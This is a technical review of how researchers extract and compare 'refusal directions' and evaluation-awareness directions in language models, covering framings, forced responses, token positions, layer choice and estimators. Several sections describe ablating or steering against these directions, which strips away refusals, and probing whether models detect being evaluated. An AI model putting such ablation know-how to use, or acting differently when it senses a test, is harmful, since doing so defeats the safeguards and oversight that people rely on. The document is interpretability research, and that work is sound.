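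If all the directions have the same length, these shares predict how similar any two of them will be:

| Framings in common | Predicted cosine | Number of the other 35 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framing only | 0.67 | 5 |
| Deployment framing only | 0.59 | 5 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 25 |

The weighted average is 0.375, which matches the measured figure. So the measured figure probably includes pairs of directions that share half their wording, and directions with entirely different wording agree less well, at about 74 degrees apart.

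By the same arithmetic, each direction has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common component. Averaging over six framings on each side would raise this to about 0.83, if further framings varied as much as these do. The common component is the best candidate for awareness of being evaluated, but it could also reflect wording that the framings share. For example, the three deployment framings that Noël prints in full all tell the model that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange, and averaging would not remove any effect of that statement.

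The cosine of 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks, because the task text is the same on both sides and largely cancels, so every task yields nearly the same difference. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. When Noël repeated this test with another researcher's contrast set, in which the wording varied from item to item, one item gave a cosine of only 0.14. The 2024 method for refusal also uses requests with varied wording, so its directions should depend more on the sample of requests than Noël's did on the sample of tasks.

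### A trend with model size that changes sign

Researchers have used directions like these to test whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated. They score each model by how well its direction separates test items labelled "testing" from those labelled "deployment". The score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group ranks above a randomly chosen item from the other. Two published studies disagree about whether the score rises or falls with model size.

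Noël computed this score for four Qwen2.5 models with each of his 36 pairs. The three pairs he displays have the same evaluation framing, a monitored trial, and differ only in the deployment framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Application sending requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
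| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. The results of both published studies fall within their range.

The −0.82 correlation is fragile because it covers only four models and comes almost entirely from the smallest, since the other three have practically the same score. Noël also calculates that if the slopes were pure noise, there would still be an 83 per cent chance that every evaluation framing produced both signs. His better evidence is that the slopes are repeatable. When he refitted them on separate halves of the test items, the two sets correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the halved test length. Both signs also appeared in six Qwen3 models and in four OLMo-2 models from another developer. A researcher who used a single pair of framings could therefore have reported either trend in good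 faith.

These results apply to refusal only by analogy between the methods, because Noël did not cross framings for refusal. The analogy is weak for the 2024 method, where the same chat template surrounds both groups and its average effect cancels out. It is much stronger for refusal contrasts that keep the request fixed and change only the text around it.

### Forcing the response

Researchers build this kind of contrast by forcing the model to refuse on one side and comply on the other. A forced-compliance prompt instructs or constrains the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can force the reply with an instruction, an answer letter or a few opening words supplied in the model's turn.

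The approach grew out of work on steering other behaviours. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), activation addition takes the difference in activations between two prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition averages that difference over many pairs. Zou and colleagues' representation engineering also starts from contrast pairs.

In the multiple-choice form of contrastive activation addition, each item is a question with two options, A and B, only one of which shows the behaviour under study. The researcher appends one letter or the other and records the activation at that letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) explains that the letter standing for the behaviour must vary randomly between items. Otherwise, subtracting one set of activations from the other would also capture the difference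 between the letters.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) sets whether the reply refuses or complies by supplying its opening words. It follows each of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions with 100 refusal openings and 100 compliance openings, which makes 10,000 examples per side. The direction is the difference between the two sides' means. The paper uses this direction as a baseline, including for a version of conditional activation steering, a method from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) that applies a refusal direction only when the prompt meets a condition.

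Because every opening follows every instruction, the two sides have the same mix of requests, and none of the requests is harmful. But each side has only 100 openings, so the design averages out wording less well than one might expect from the large number of examples. Adding more Alpaca instructions would not increase that number of openings.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses natural responses for its refusal direction and prompted responses for a second direction. For the refusal direction, it takes harmful prompts from a sample of 2,500 BeaverTails examples and divides them by whether the unmodified model refuses. The second direction separates refusals that include an explanation or a constructive suggestion from bare refusals, and the paper uses different system messages to produce the two kinds.

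### What forced responses hold constant and what they add

When harmful requests that the model naturally refuses are contrasted with ones it naturally answers, the two sides can differ in how much harm the model detects. Forcing the response largely avoids this problem because the same request appears on both sides, so the model's estimate of its harm should be similar unless the framing changes it.

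The price is that the framing now differs between the sides:

| How the reply is fixed | What stays the same | What the direction may contain besides refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (natural refusals) | The harm label | Different requests, how serious the harm is, whether the model recognised it |
| Instruction | The request | The instruction's wording, the effect of obeying an unusual order |
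| Answer letter | The question and its options | The letter, the effect of having just answered a test question |
| Opening words | The request | The words supplied, the effect of continuing a reply already begun |

More requests will not remove the added components. If the two framings make a difference of $\delta$ along the refusal direction $e_R$, and their wording contributes $w_f - w_g$, then

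$$r = \delta\, e_R + (w_f - w_g)$$

however many requests go into the average. Suppose that $\delta = 2$ and that the wording difference has length 2 and is perpendicular to $e_R$. The measured direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with refusal. A second researcher whose wording difference is perpendicular to the first one's would get the same 0.71, but the two measured directions would have a cosine of only 0.5.

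An instruction to refuse or comply may also put the model in a state unlike any that occurs in normal use. When the instruction makes a model refuse a harmless request, nothing in the request calls for refusal. When it makes the model answer a harmful request, the activations may represent the harm, the instruction and some conflict between them. The resulting direction could represent obeying instructions about refusal, which may differ from refusal itself. The researcher also has to check that the instruction works, because if the model would still refuse a request it was told to answer, its activations don't belong in the compliance average.

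When the supplied opening words already contain the start of a refusal, the model only has to continue it, so its activations may contain little information about what would have produced a refusal in the first place. The measured direction also depends on which tokens are averaged. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that averaging over all the tokens of a long contrast prompt can introduce effects of length, and suggests that the last token may be more informative. But if the refusal openings tend to end in different words from the compliance openings, a direction taken from the last token will partly reflect that difference in wording.

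*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses a steering task that separates the words of a reply from the reason for it. The task adds a question that reverses the usual link between harm and wording, so the correct reply to a harmful request opens with a word of acceptance and the correct reply to a harmless one opens with a word of refusal. A researcher could use similar prompts to check a forced-response direction. The direction has captured the opening word if scores along it still follow that word when it no longer signals a refusal.

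### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of forcing methods. It uses Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, and 36 multiple-choice datasets about the personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours of AI assistants. For each dataset, the study builds directions from the same questions with seven types of prompt.

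The prompt types combine three ingredients: an answer supplied at the end, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that show or avoid it. There are seven types, because each needs at least one ingredient to make the positive and negative prompts differ.

The cosines between directions of different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, since directions of the same type had cosines above 0.99 when computed from 200 to 500 questions, and the comparison used 250. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a cosine of 0.07 may be barely higher than chance, because activations spread unevenly through the space.

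In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) breaks the range down. Cosines ran from 0.25 to 0.86 among the four types with a supplied answer, and the highest were between types that also had an instruction, examples or both. Among the three types without a supplied answer, they ran from 0.32 to 0.44. The lowest values must therefore come from comparing types that supply the answer with types that don't. Those comparisons also change where the activation is read, which is at the answer when it is supplied and at the last token before the answer when it isn't. Braun suggests that producing an answer and producing whatever follows it require different representations, so wording may not be the main cause of the lowest cosines. The figures of 0.32 to 0.44 are better evidence about wording, because the reading position is the same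 for all three types.

Although the directions differed, they had similar effects on average. Steering with each type increased the target behaviours overall, and no type was clearly the best. Datasets that responded strongly to one type usually responded strongly to the others, with many correlations above 0.8. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, where some correlations were negative, so two directions with the same average effect can evidently affect the same question differently. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions.

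The thesis also reports a result that parallels Noël's single-task results. Directions from prompts with an instruction but no supplied answer converged very quickly, with as few as ten pairs giving a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from the full set. Braun attributes this to instructions and examples bringing out the behaviour more consistently. A simpler explanation is that every pair contains the same instructions and so produces much the same difference in activation. Fast convergence would then reflect the repeated text and would not show how well the direction captures the behaviour.

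### The missing experiment for refusal

There appears to be no published study comparing forced and naturally occurring refusal directions in the same model. Results for other behaviours suggest that the two directions could differ greatly, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much, because refusal may produce a stronger and more uniform signal than an attitude in a multiple-choice questionnaire.

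A suitable experiment would extract directions in several ways from one pool of requests, keeping the model, layer, token position and estimator fixed. The pool should contain harmful requests that the model refuses and others that it answers, and the same for harmless requests. Along with the natural contrasts, the experiment would include instruction contrasts with several paraphrases on each side, crossed as in Noël's design. Contrasts with supplied openings need a natural counterpart at the same position. To get one, the researcher could sample several replies to each request, find requests that the model both refused and answered, and read the activations at the same point in each reply.

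A researcher would learn the most from two comparisons. The first is whether the cosine between the forced and natural directions falls below the highest value that noise allows, which can be estimated by splitting the requests in half. The second is whether two forced directions have a lower cosine when they use different paraphrases than when they use the same ones. If wording dominates, forced directions will agree almost perfectly only when they share the same wording, and averaging over paraphrases will bring the forced direction closer to the natural one. If the averaged direction remains far from the natural one, forced and natural refusals probably involve different states.

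The experiment also needs a control for instructions in general. For example, the researcher could extract a direction from two instructions about which language to reply in. A large cosine between this direction and the forced-refusal direction would show that part of the forced-refusal direction reflects instruction-following. Finally, the researcher could score natural refusals and answers to new requests along the forced-refusal direction to see whether it separates them.

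### Multiple-choice questions

Changes of format also affect refusal when they aren't meant to. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studies 3,668 four-option questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It makes an open-ended version of each question by removing the options and rewording the 830 questions that needed it. It then samples ten replies to each open-ended version from Llama-3.1-8B and groups the questions by how often the model refused. In multiple-choice format, the model almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in the open-ended version.

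The study uses one set of refusal directions for both formats, extracted from BeaverTails prompts. It therefore measures how the format moves the activations relative to a fixed direction, not how it changes the direction. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between activations and the direction were:

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
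| Open-ended questions the model usually refuses | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple-choice format | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Benign reference prompts | about 0.03 |

The multiple-choice questions scored almost as low as benign prompts. In the open-ended version, the cosine rose with how often the model refused a question. This pattern disappeared in the multiple-choice version, so the format did more than lower every score by the same amount. The evidence from the second model, Qwen3-8B, is much weaker because its cosines were near zero in both formats and the relevant groups contained only 40 and 27 questions.

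The two versions differ in their options, system messages and the form of answer they ask for, so the study also varied parts of the multiple-choice prompt separately. Adding an instruction to answer only with a letter cut the probability of a refusal opening in Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.5 to about 0.05. A sentence that only presented the item as a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Three paraphrases gave similar results, and placing the instruction in the system message or the user's turn made no clear difference. Most of the effect therefore comes from restricting the answer, not from listing the options.

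This is a problem for contrasts that use answer letters to measure refusal, because the ordinary refusal signal seems to be faint in the multiple-choice format. The finding may not carry over completely, since the study read the activations before the model gave its answer, whereas contrastive activation addition reads them at a letter the researcher has supplied. A natural contrast would also be hard to build in this format, because the model refuses too few questions to form a group.

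### Chat and agent formats

A chat model can also work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over several turns. The agent's prompt typically contains tool descriptions and formatting rules as well as the request. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) mostly takes directions extracted in ordinary chat and measures the steering strength needed in each format to produce half of the maximum effect.

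When Pinto steered models towards refusal, Qwen2.5-7B needed 37 per cent less strength in the agent format than in chat, and Gemma-3-12B needed 38 per cent less. Llama-3.1-8B needed 21 per cent more, although under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths the interval for this difference just includes zero. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. The increase in Llama counts against explaining these differences by the length of the activations. Activations in the agent format were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the cases Pinto measured, so a vector of a given length is a larger change relative to them, which might be expected to reduce the strength needed in every model.

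Pinto also measured the cosine between the unsteered activations and the steering direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine at the last prompt token was −0.33 in chat and −0.18 in the agent format, and it differed between formats in all five cases he checked. As with the multiple-choice questions, the format moves the activations relative to a fixed direction. However, the prompts also differ in content. Pinto notes that the chat system message contains a directive encouraging compliance, which the agent prompt lacks.

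At one layer of one model, Pinto also extracted a new direction from the same instructions placed inside the agent format, to test whether the difference in required strength arises only because the original direction came from chat. The agent format needed less strength in all 20 usable comparisons, some of which used the chat direction and some the agent one. The size of the shift differed between the two directions by a factor of at most 1.49, below the limit of 2 that he had set in advance.

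He does not rule out that the place of extraction matters. The 20 comparisons overlap so much that he counts them as four blocks. When he steered towards refusal, the chat direction needed about 2.3 times as much strength as the agent direction to produce the same shift. When he steered away from refusal, the estimates suggested the reverse, but none of the six was clearly different from zero.

All these comparisons concern the effects of steering. Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types produced directions with similar average effects, even though the cosine between some pairs was as low as 0.07. Pinto's chat and agent directions could therefore be nearly identical or far apart. Comparing the cosine between them with the cosine between two extractions in the same format would show which is the case.

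## How do the layer and token position change what is measured?

Arditi and colleagues obtained 160 candidate directions in Llama-3 8B, all from template tokens. Reading the activations at the end of the request itself gives more candidates. These vectors all come from the same prompts and the same subtraction, but they may measure different things because the model computes different things at each layer and position.

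### Why position matters

A language model predicts the next token at every position. The token after the end of the request is a template marker that is the same in every prompt, so the model can predict it without any information about the reply. The token after the end of the template starts the reply, so the activation at the last template token must contain whatever determines whether the reply begins with a refusal, although the model may prepare the reply earlier.

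The subtraction also removes different things at the two positions. Each layer adds the output of attention, which copies information from earlier tokens, and of an MLP, which processes each token separately. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two groups' means, the direction at position $i$ and layer $l$ is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \Delta e_i + \sum_{k<l}\left(\Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

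where $e$ is the token's embedding, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. At a template token $\Delta e_i$ is zero, so any difference must have arrived through attention. At the last request token it usually isn't zero. If more of the harmless requests end in a question mark, the direction will contain some "question mark".

Reading at a template token reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because attention can copy the identity of the request's last token forward. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the request's last token explained 19 to 57 per cent of the variance in scores along a refusal direction read at the end of the prompt.

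### Sorting the mismatched cases

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last request token with the last template token in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position and layer, they computed the mean activation of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then took the two mismatched cells of the four-cell design, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which mean these activations resembled more. Their score for an activation $h$ is

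$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score puts the request with the refused harmful ones.

At the last request token, the mismatched cases (harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused) mostly resembled requests of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they resembled requests that got the same response. This pattern appeared from early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and all the template tokens. When they averaged over layers 9 to 20, the last request token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched case grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

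The test shows whether harm or refusal changes the activation more at each token, which is weaker than showing that harmfulness is at one token and refusal at the other. Suppose harm moves an activation by a distance $H$ and refusal moves it by $R$ in a perpendicular direction. A harmful request that the model answered is then at distance $R$ from the refused harmful mean and $H$ from the answered harmless mean, so it is closer to the refused harmful mean whenever $H > R$. A lot of information about harm could therefore remain at the template token even if refusal changes the activation more there. The score uses cosines instead of distances, but roughly the same reasoning applies. Zhao and colleagues also note that zero may not be the right threshold.

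The examples also seem to differ between positions. The paper's appendix indicates that a harmful request counted as answered at a given position if the model answered it when the prompt ended there. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so many of the answered requests had to come from SorryBench, which includes categories that models often answer. If those requests are milder, they would be closer to the harmless mean at any position, which would exaggerate the contrast between the two tokens.

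### Two directions from one contrast

Zhao and colleagues compute the difference in means at two token positions. They call the result at the last request token the harmfulness direction and the result at the last template token the refusal direction. At both positions, they mainly compare refused harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with harmless requests that the model answered, so the two measurements differ mainly in token position.

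In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, so one accounts for about 1 per cent of the other's squared length. To show that this is low, the paper reports average cosines with the refusal direction of 0.57 for new refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones. Those figures compare activations with a direction, so a better reference would be the cosine between two directions extracted at the same position from separate halves of the prompts.

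Even a reliably low cosine wouldn't prove that the directions represent different things. When attention copies information from one token to another, it multiplies that information by a matrix, which can change its direction. The same information about harm could therefore lie along different directions at the two tokens.

The token position also affects how much the choice of harmful prompts matters. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for different risk categories. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. Two researchers using different harmful prompts would therefore get much more similar directions at the last template token.

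Ordinary steering doesn't separate the harmfulness and refusal directions well. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, but a weaker effect of the same kind is little evidence of what a vector represents.

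### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues test whether a vector makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful or only promotes the wording of refusals. They add a question after the request, such as whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the vector makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, adding it should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If it only promotes refusal wording, the answer should stay "No".

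The results for Qwen2 followed this pattern:

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it leaves "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if the direction affects the opening word. Llama-3 gave similar results with a differently worded question. Zhao and colleagues adapted the question to each model because the models sometimes answered the original request instead.

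The table compares interventions made at different token positions. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the template. They used every token for the refusal direction because it had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they added it only to the request. This difference in positions could partly explain the opposite answers.

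The failed version may be the better evidence because its result, though less striking than opposite effects, is easier to interpret. In that version, both vectors acted on the request alone, and only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, vectors extracted at the last request token changed the answer more than vectors extracted at neighbouring tokens did.

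The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary chat, so it can't simply be a vector for the word "Certainly". But it might represent something broader than harm, such as a sensitive subject or an alarming word, and that could be why the model answers "Certainly" to the question about harm. A useful control would keep the same two answer words but ask about an unrelated property, such as whether the request concerns food, since a harmfulness direction should not change those answers.

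Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal, and they leave open whether the two are interleaved in other ways. The evidence supports that limited claim for these models, which have seven or eight billion parameters. It also means a "refusal direction" extracted at the last token of the request may mostly represent harmfulness.

### The chance level at a template token

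Cosines between directions also need a different baseline at some positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that activations occupy only 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the control token where the template hands over to the reply. It measures this with the participation ratio, which for activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

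The formula for vectors with unequal variances then gives a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$, or 0.26 to 0.35, between two unrelated vectors. If we split the prompts into two arbitrary groups, then independently split them again, the directions from the two splits would have a cosine of about this size, positive or negative.

This arithmetic suggests caution even about cosines between two directions read at this token, which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* exempts from its warnings about low dimensionality. Joad and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.28 between their two refusal contrasts at the template token just before the reply. If that token has a similar bottleneck, 0.28 is no higher than chance.

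### From early layers to late ones

A direction's effects also change with depth. In Gemma-2 9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated a direction associated with refusing harmful requests at three layers. Ablation at layer 9 had almost no effect on those refusals, but ablation at layers 20 and 31 did affect them. At layer 31, it also affected a different category of refusal and changed some replies from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings. The late direction therefore seems to affect how the model refuses as well as whether it refuses.

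In the last layers, a direction may encode little more than a response's opening words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) passed a layer-28 direction from Qwen3-1.7B through the part of the model that converts activations into token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", which often begins this model's response when it declines to answer because it doesn't know. This is a different kind of refusal from the one Arditi and colleagues studied, but it illustrates why they excluded the last fifth of the layers.

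*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This raised the probability of refusal words as measured at that layer, but the increase faded within about two layers. The same direction did produce refusals when the steering continued throughout the reply. Testing only the first word of a reply could therefore rule out an early layer that would pass a test on full replies.

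### Models that reason before replying

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the reply. The last template token comes just before this reasoning, so an activation measured there may precede whatever determines whether the model refuses.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five reasoning traces per prompt from four reasoning models, then five replies per trace. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full answer). In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.045 across all replies to a prompt and 0.003 among replies that followed the same trace. In a version of Llama-3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding figures were 0.212 and 0.108.

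A drop like the second one could come partly from how the standard deviation is calculated. If one reply in 25 differs from the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.20 over all 25 but averages 0.08 over five groups of five, even if the traces have no influence. This effect can't explain the fifteen-fold drop in GPT-OSS, though. It also can't explain why, in every model, replies to some prompts split almost evenly overall but agreed within each trace.

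When a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, a direction extracted at the end of the prompt can't predict which it will do. The activation there is the same in both cases, so it can reflect at most a tendency to refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted two difference-in-means directions per model. For the prompt-end direction, they averaged activations over the template tokens and compared prompts that the model nearly always refused with prompts that it nearly always answered. For the reasoning direction, they averaged over every token of the trace and compared traces that always led to a refusal with traces that always led to an answer. They describe the cosines between the two as generally quite low. As a causal test, they ablated each direction at the layer where this worked best and measured refusals on 487 new prompts:

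| Model | Layer, prompt end | Layer, reasoning | Refusals, no ablation | Prompt-end direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | 23 | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 21 | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 23 | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 19 | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Refusal depended on both directions in every model, but neither direction had the stronger effect in all of them. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, ablating the prompt-end direction gave slightly higher answer scores than ablating the reasoning direction in three models. In the fourth, the distilled Llama, the average score was 0.29 with the prompt-end direction ablated and 0.89 with the reasoning direction ablated.

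Ablation also had more side effects in these tests than in the original ones on chat models. Ablating the reasoning direction typically lowered scores on unrelated reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 per cent. On the 24 prompts, ablating the prompt-end direction left 40 per cent of GPT-OSS's outputs unfinished. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore come from general disruption to the models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. The low cosines between the two directions are weak evidence for this on their own, because the directions differ in their contrast sets as well as in position. A mean over whole traces also includes any other difference between the two kinds of trace, such as vocabulary or length. Using the same prompts and traces for both directions would remove the difference in contrast sets.

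### Choosing by output or by activation

The candidate directions differ, so the rule for choosing among them affects which direction is measured. Arditi and colleagues chose using the probability that the model's reply would open with a typical refusal word. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that does not use the model's output.

Their method starts from the same kind of candidates, taken from every layer at the last five template tokens. It finds the 10 per cent of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations, and it uses these layers to judge every candidate. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the mean activations of harmless and harmful validation prompts there. Steering the harmless prompts with the candidate gives $\bar a_+$, and ablating the candidate on the harmful ones gives $\bar b_-$. COSMIC picks the candidate with the highest

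$$\cos(\bar a_+, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_-)$$

COSMIC chooses the candidate direction that best makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in the model's internal activations, and harmful prompts resemble harmless ones. It excludes late layers and candidates that disrupt the model too much on harmless prompts.

Siu and colleagues ran both rules on eight models and got a choice from each rule in seven of them. Token −1 is the last template token:

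| Model | Output rule: token, layer | COSMIC: token, layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | −5, 25 | −5, 25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −5, 11 | −5, 10 |
| Llama-3 8B | −5, 12 | −1, 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3, 50 | −3, 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, 15 | −1, 15 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −1, 23 | −2, 23 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, 14 | −4, 14 |

The two rules choose layers at most one apart, but they choose different tokens in three of the seven models. The type of intervention can change the chosen layer more than the rule does. When Siu and colleagues kept the output rule but replaced ordinary steering and ablation with a version that preserves the harmless baseline, the chosen layer in Llama-3.1 70B moved from 25 to 41.

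The rules should disagree most when refusals have unusual wording or when the model refuses everything, since the output rule then has nothing to distinguish. Siu and colleagues simulated the second case with a system message that ordered the model to refuse every prompt. When only the validation prompts had this message, COSMIC chose the same token and layer as before in 10 of 12 tests. When the prompts used to build the candidates also had the message, COSMIC made the same choice as before in only one of 12. This suggests that COSMIC can choose well without relying on refusal wording, provided the candidates contain the contrast it needs.

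COSMIC can give a high score to a candidate that has little to do with refusal. Adding $\mu - \nu$ to activations with mean $\nu$ gives activations with mean $\mu$, whatever the difference represents, so a candidate that mostly represents topic can still make harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The output rule would reject that candidate if it had no effect on refusal. Siu and colleagues found a related problem at the last template token of Llama-3.1 70B, where candidates from later layers got high similarity scores that they regard as false positives. They attribute this to the token's closeness to the start of the reply, and added a filter to remove such candidates.

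For the eighth model, Gemma-2 27B, the output rule found no direction, and COSMIC chose one from layer 0 that had almost no effect on refusal. If layer 0 means the input to the first layer, the template token's activation there is identical in every prompt, so the difference in means is zero. A vector that has no effect gets a COSMIC score of $2\cos(\bar a, \bar b)$, which is close to the maximum of 2 when the two groups' activations are already nearly parallel, as they are in this model.

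### Why the best layer is unstable

Other studies choose the layer by other rules. *EmoRSS* (2026) uses the layer where a probe best separates refused from answered requests, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. The rule can greatly affect which layer is chosen. For a direction representing the use of analogies, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared the layer with the best steering results to the layer where the direction stopped changing much. The two layers were 3 to 25 layers apart in all 14 models.

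Choosing the layer with the highest separation score works poorly when many layers score about the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured AUROC across layers for truthfulness, sentiment and a set of factual questions. AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards. In Qwen, the layer the study used averaged 0.957, and the best layer averaged 0.960.

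A difference that small is hard to detect. With 100 prompts per group, an AUROC of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.014. Scores at two layers share much of their noise because they come from the same prompts. If their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.006, and a layer that is truly worse by 0.003 would score higher roughly a third of the time. With ten layers this close together, which one scores highest depends mostly on which prompts were sampled.

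Layers with nearly equal separation scores can have different directions, because each layer adds something to the difference between the groups. If the layers between two candidates add a difference that is perpendicular to the original and equally long, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Two researchers could therefore follow the same rule for choosing a layer, get almost identical separation scores and still report noticeably different vectors.

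Steering results usually vary more across layers than separation scores do, as the Gemma-2 9B ablations show, so choosing the layer and token by behaviour should often be more stable. Different choices can still perform almost equally well, however. In Qwen2.5 72B, adding the refuse-everything message to the validation prompts moved COSMIC's choice from layer 49 to layer 58 and to a different token, but the share of harmless prompts that the model refused under steering fell only from 69 to 63 per cent, and the effect of ablation barely changed.

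Taking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result, more so when there are more layers to choose from. Noël's best-layer scores came from models with 24 to 36 layers, so the number of layers could explain a little of the variation he found between models of different sizes.

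## Do difference-in-means, probes and other estimators find the same direction?

Different estimators can produce different refusal directions from the same prompts, layer and token position, and the differences can be large. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared six candidate directions for one kind of refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, and their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.09 to 0.64.

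### What each estimator optimises

The difference-in-means direction is $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ is the mean activation for refused requests and $\mu_0$ is the mean for answered requests. The within-group covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary around their own group's mean.

Difference-in-means uses only $\delta$, the direction along which the two group means are furthest apart. It does not account for the spread within each group.

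Linear discriminant analysis does take the spread into account. It looks for the direction $w$ that maximises

$$\frac{(w^{\top}\delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}$$

which is the squared gap between the means divided by the variance within the groups. The solution is $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$ predicts the prompts' labels as well as possible. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

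Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance. Researchers apply it either to the pooled activations of refused and answered prompts or to paired differences, subtracting each answered prompt's activation from that of its refused partner.

A researcher can also train a vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes refusal as likely as possible. Another option is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The researcher then picks the direction most closely associated with refusal.

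| Estimator | What it optimises | Close to $\delta$ when |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Gap between the projected means | Always |
| Linear discriminant | Gap relative to the spread within groups | The spread is about equal in all directions |
| Logistic regression | Predictions of the labels | The spread is about equal, or a strong penalty keeps the weights small |
| First component of paired differences | Variance of the differences | The mean difference is large and stays in the calculation |
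| First component of pooled activations | Variance of the activations | The gap between groups is large compared with the spread |
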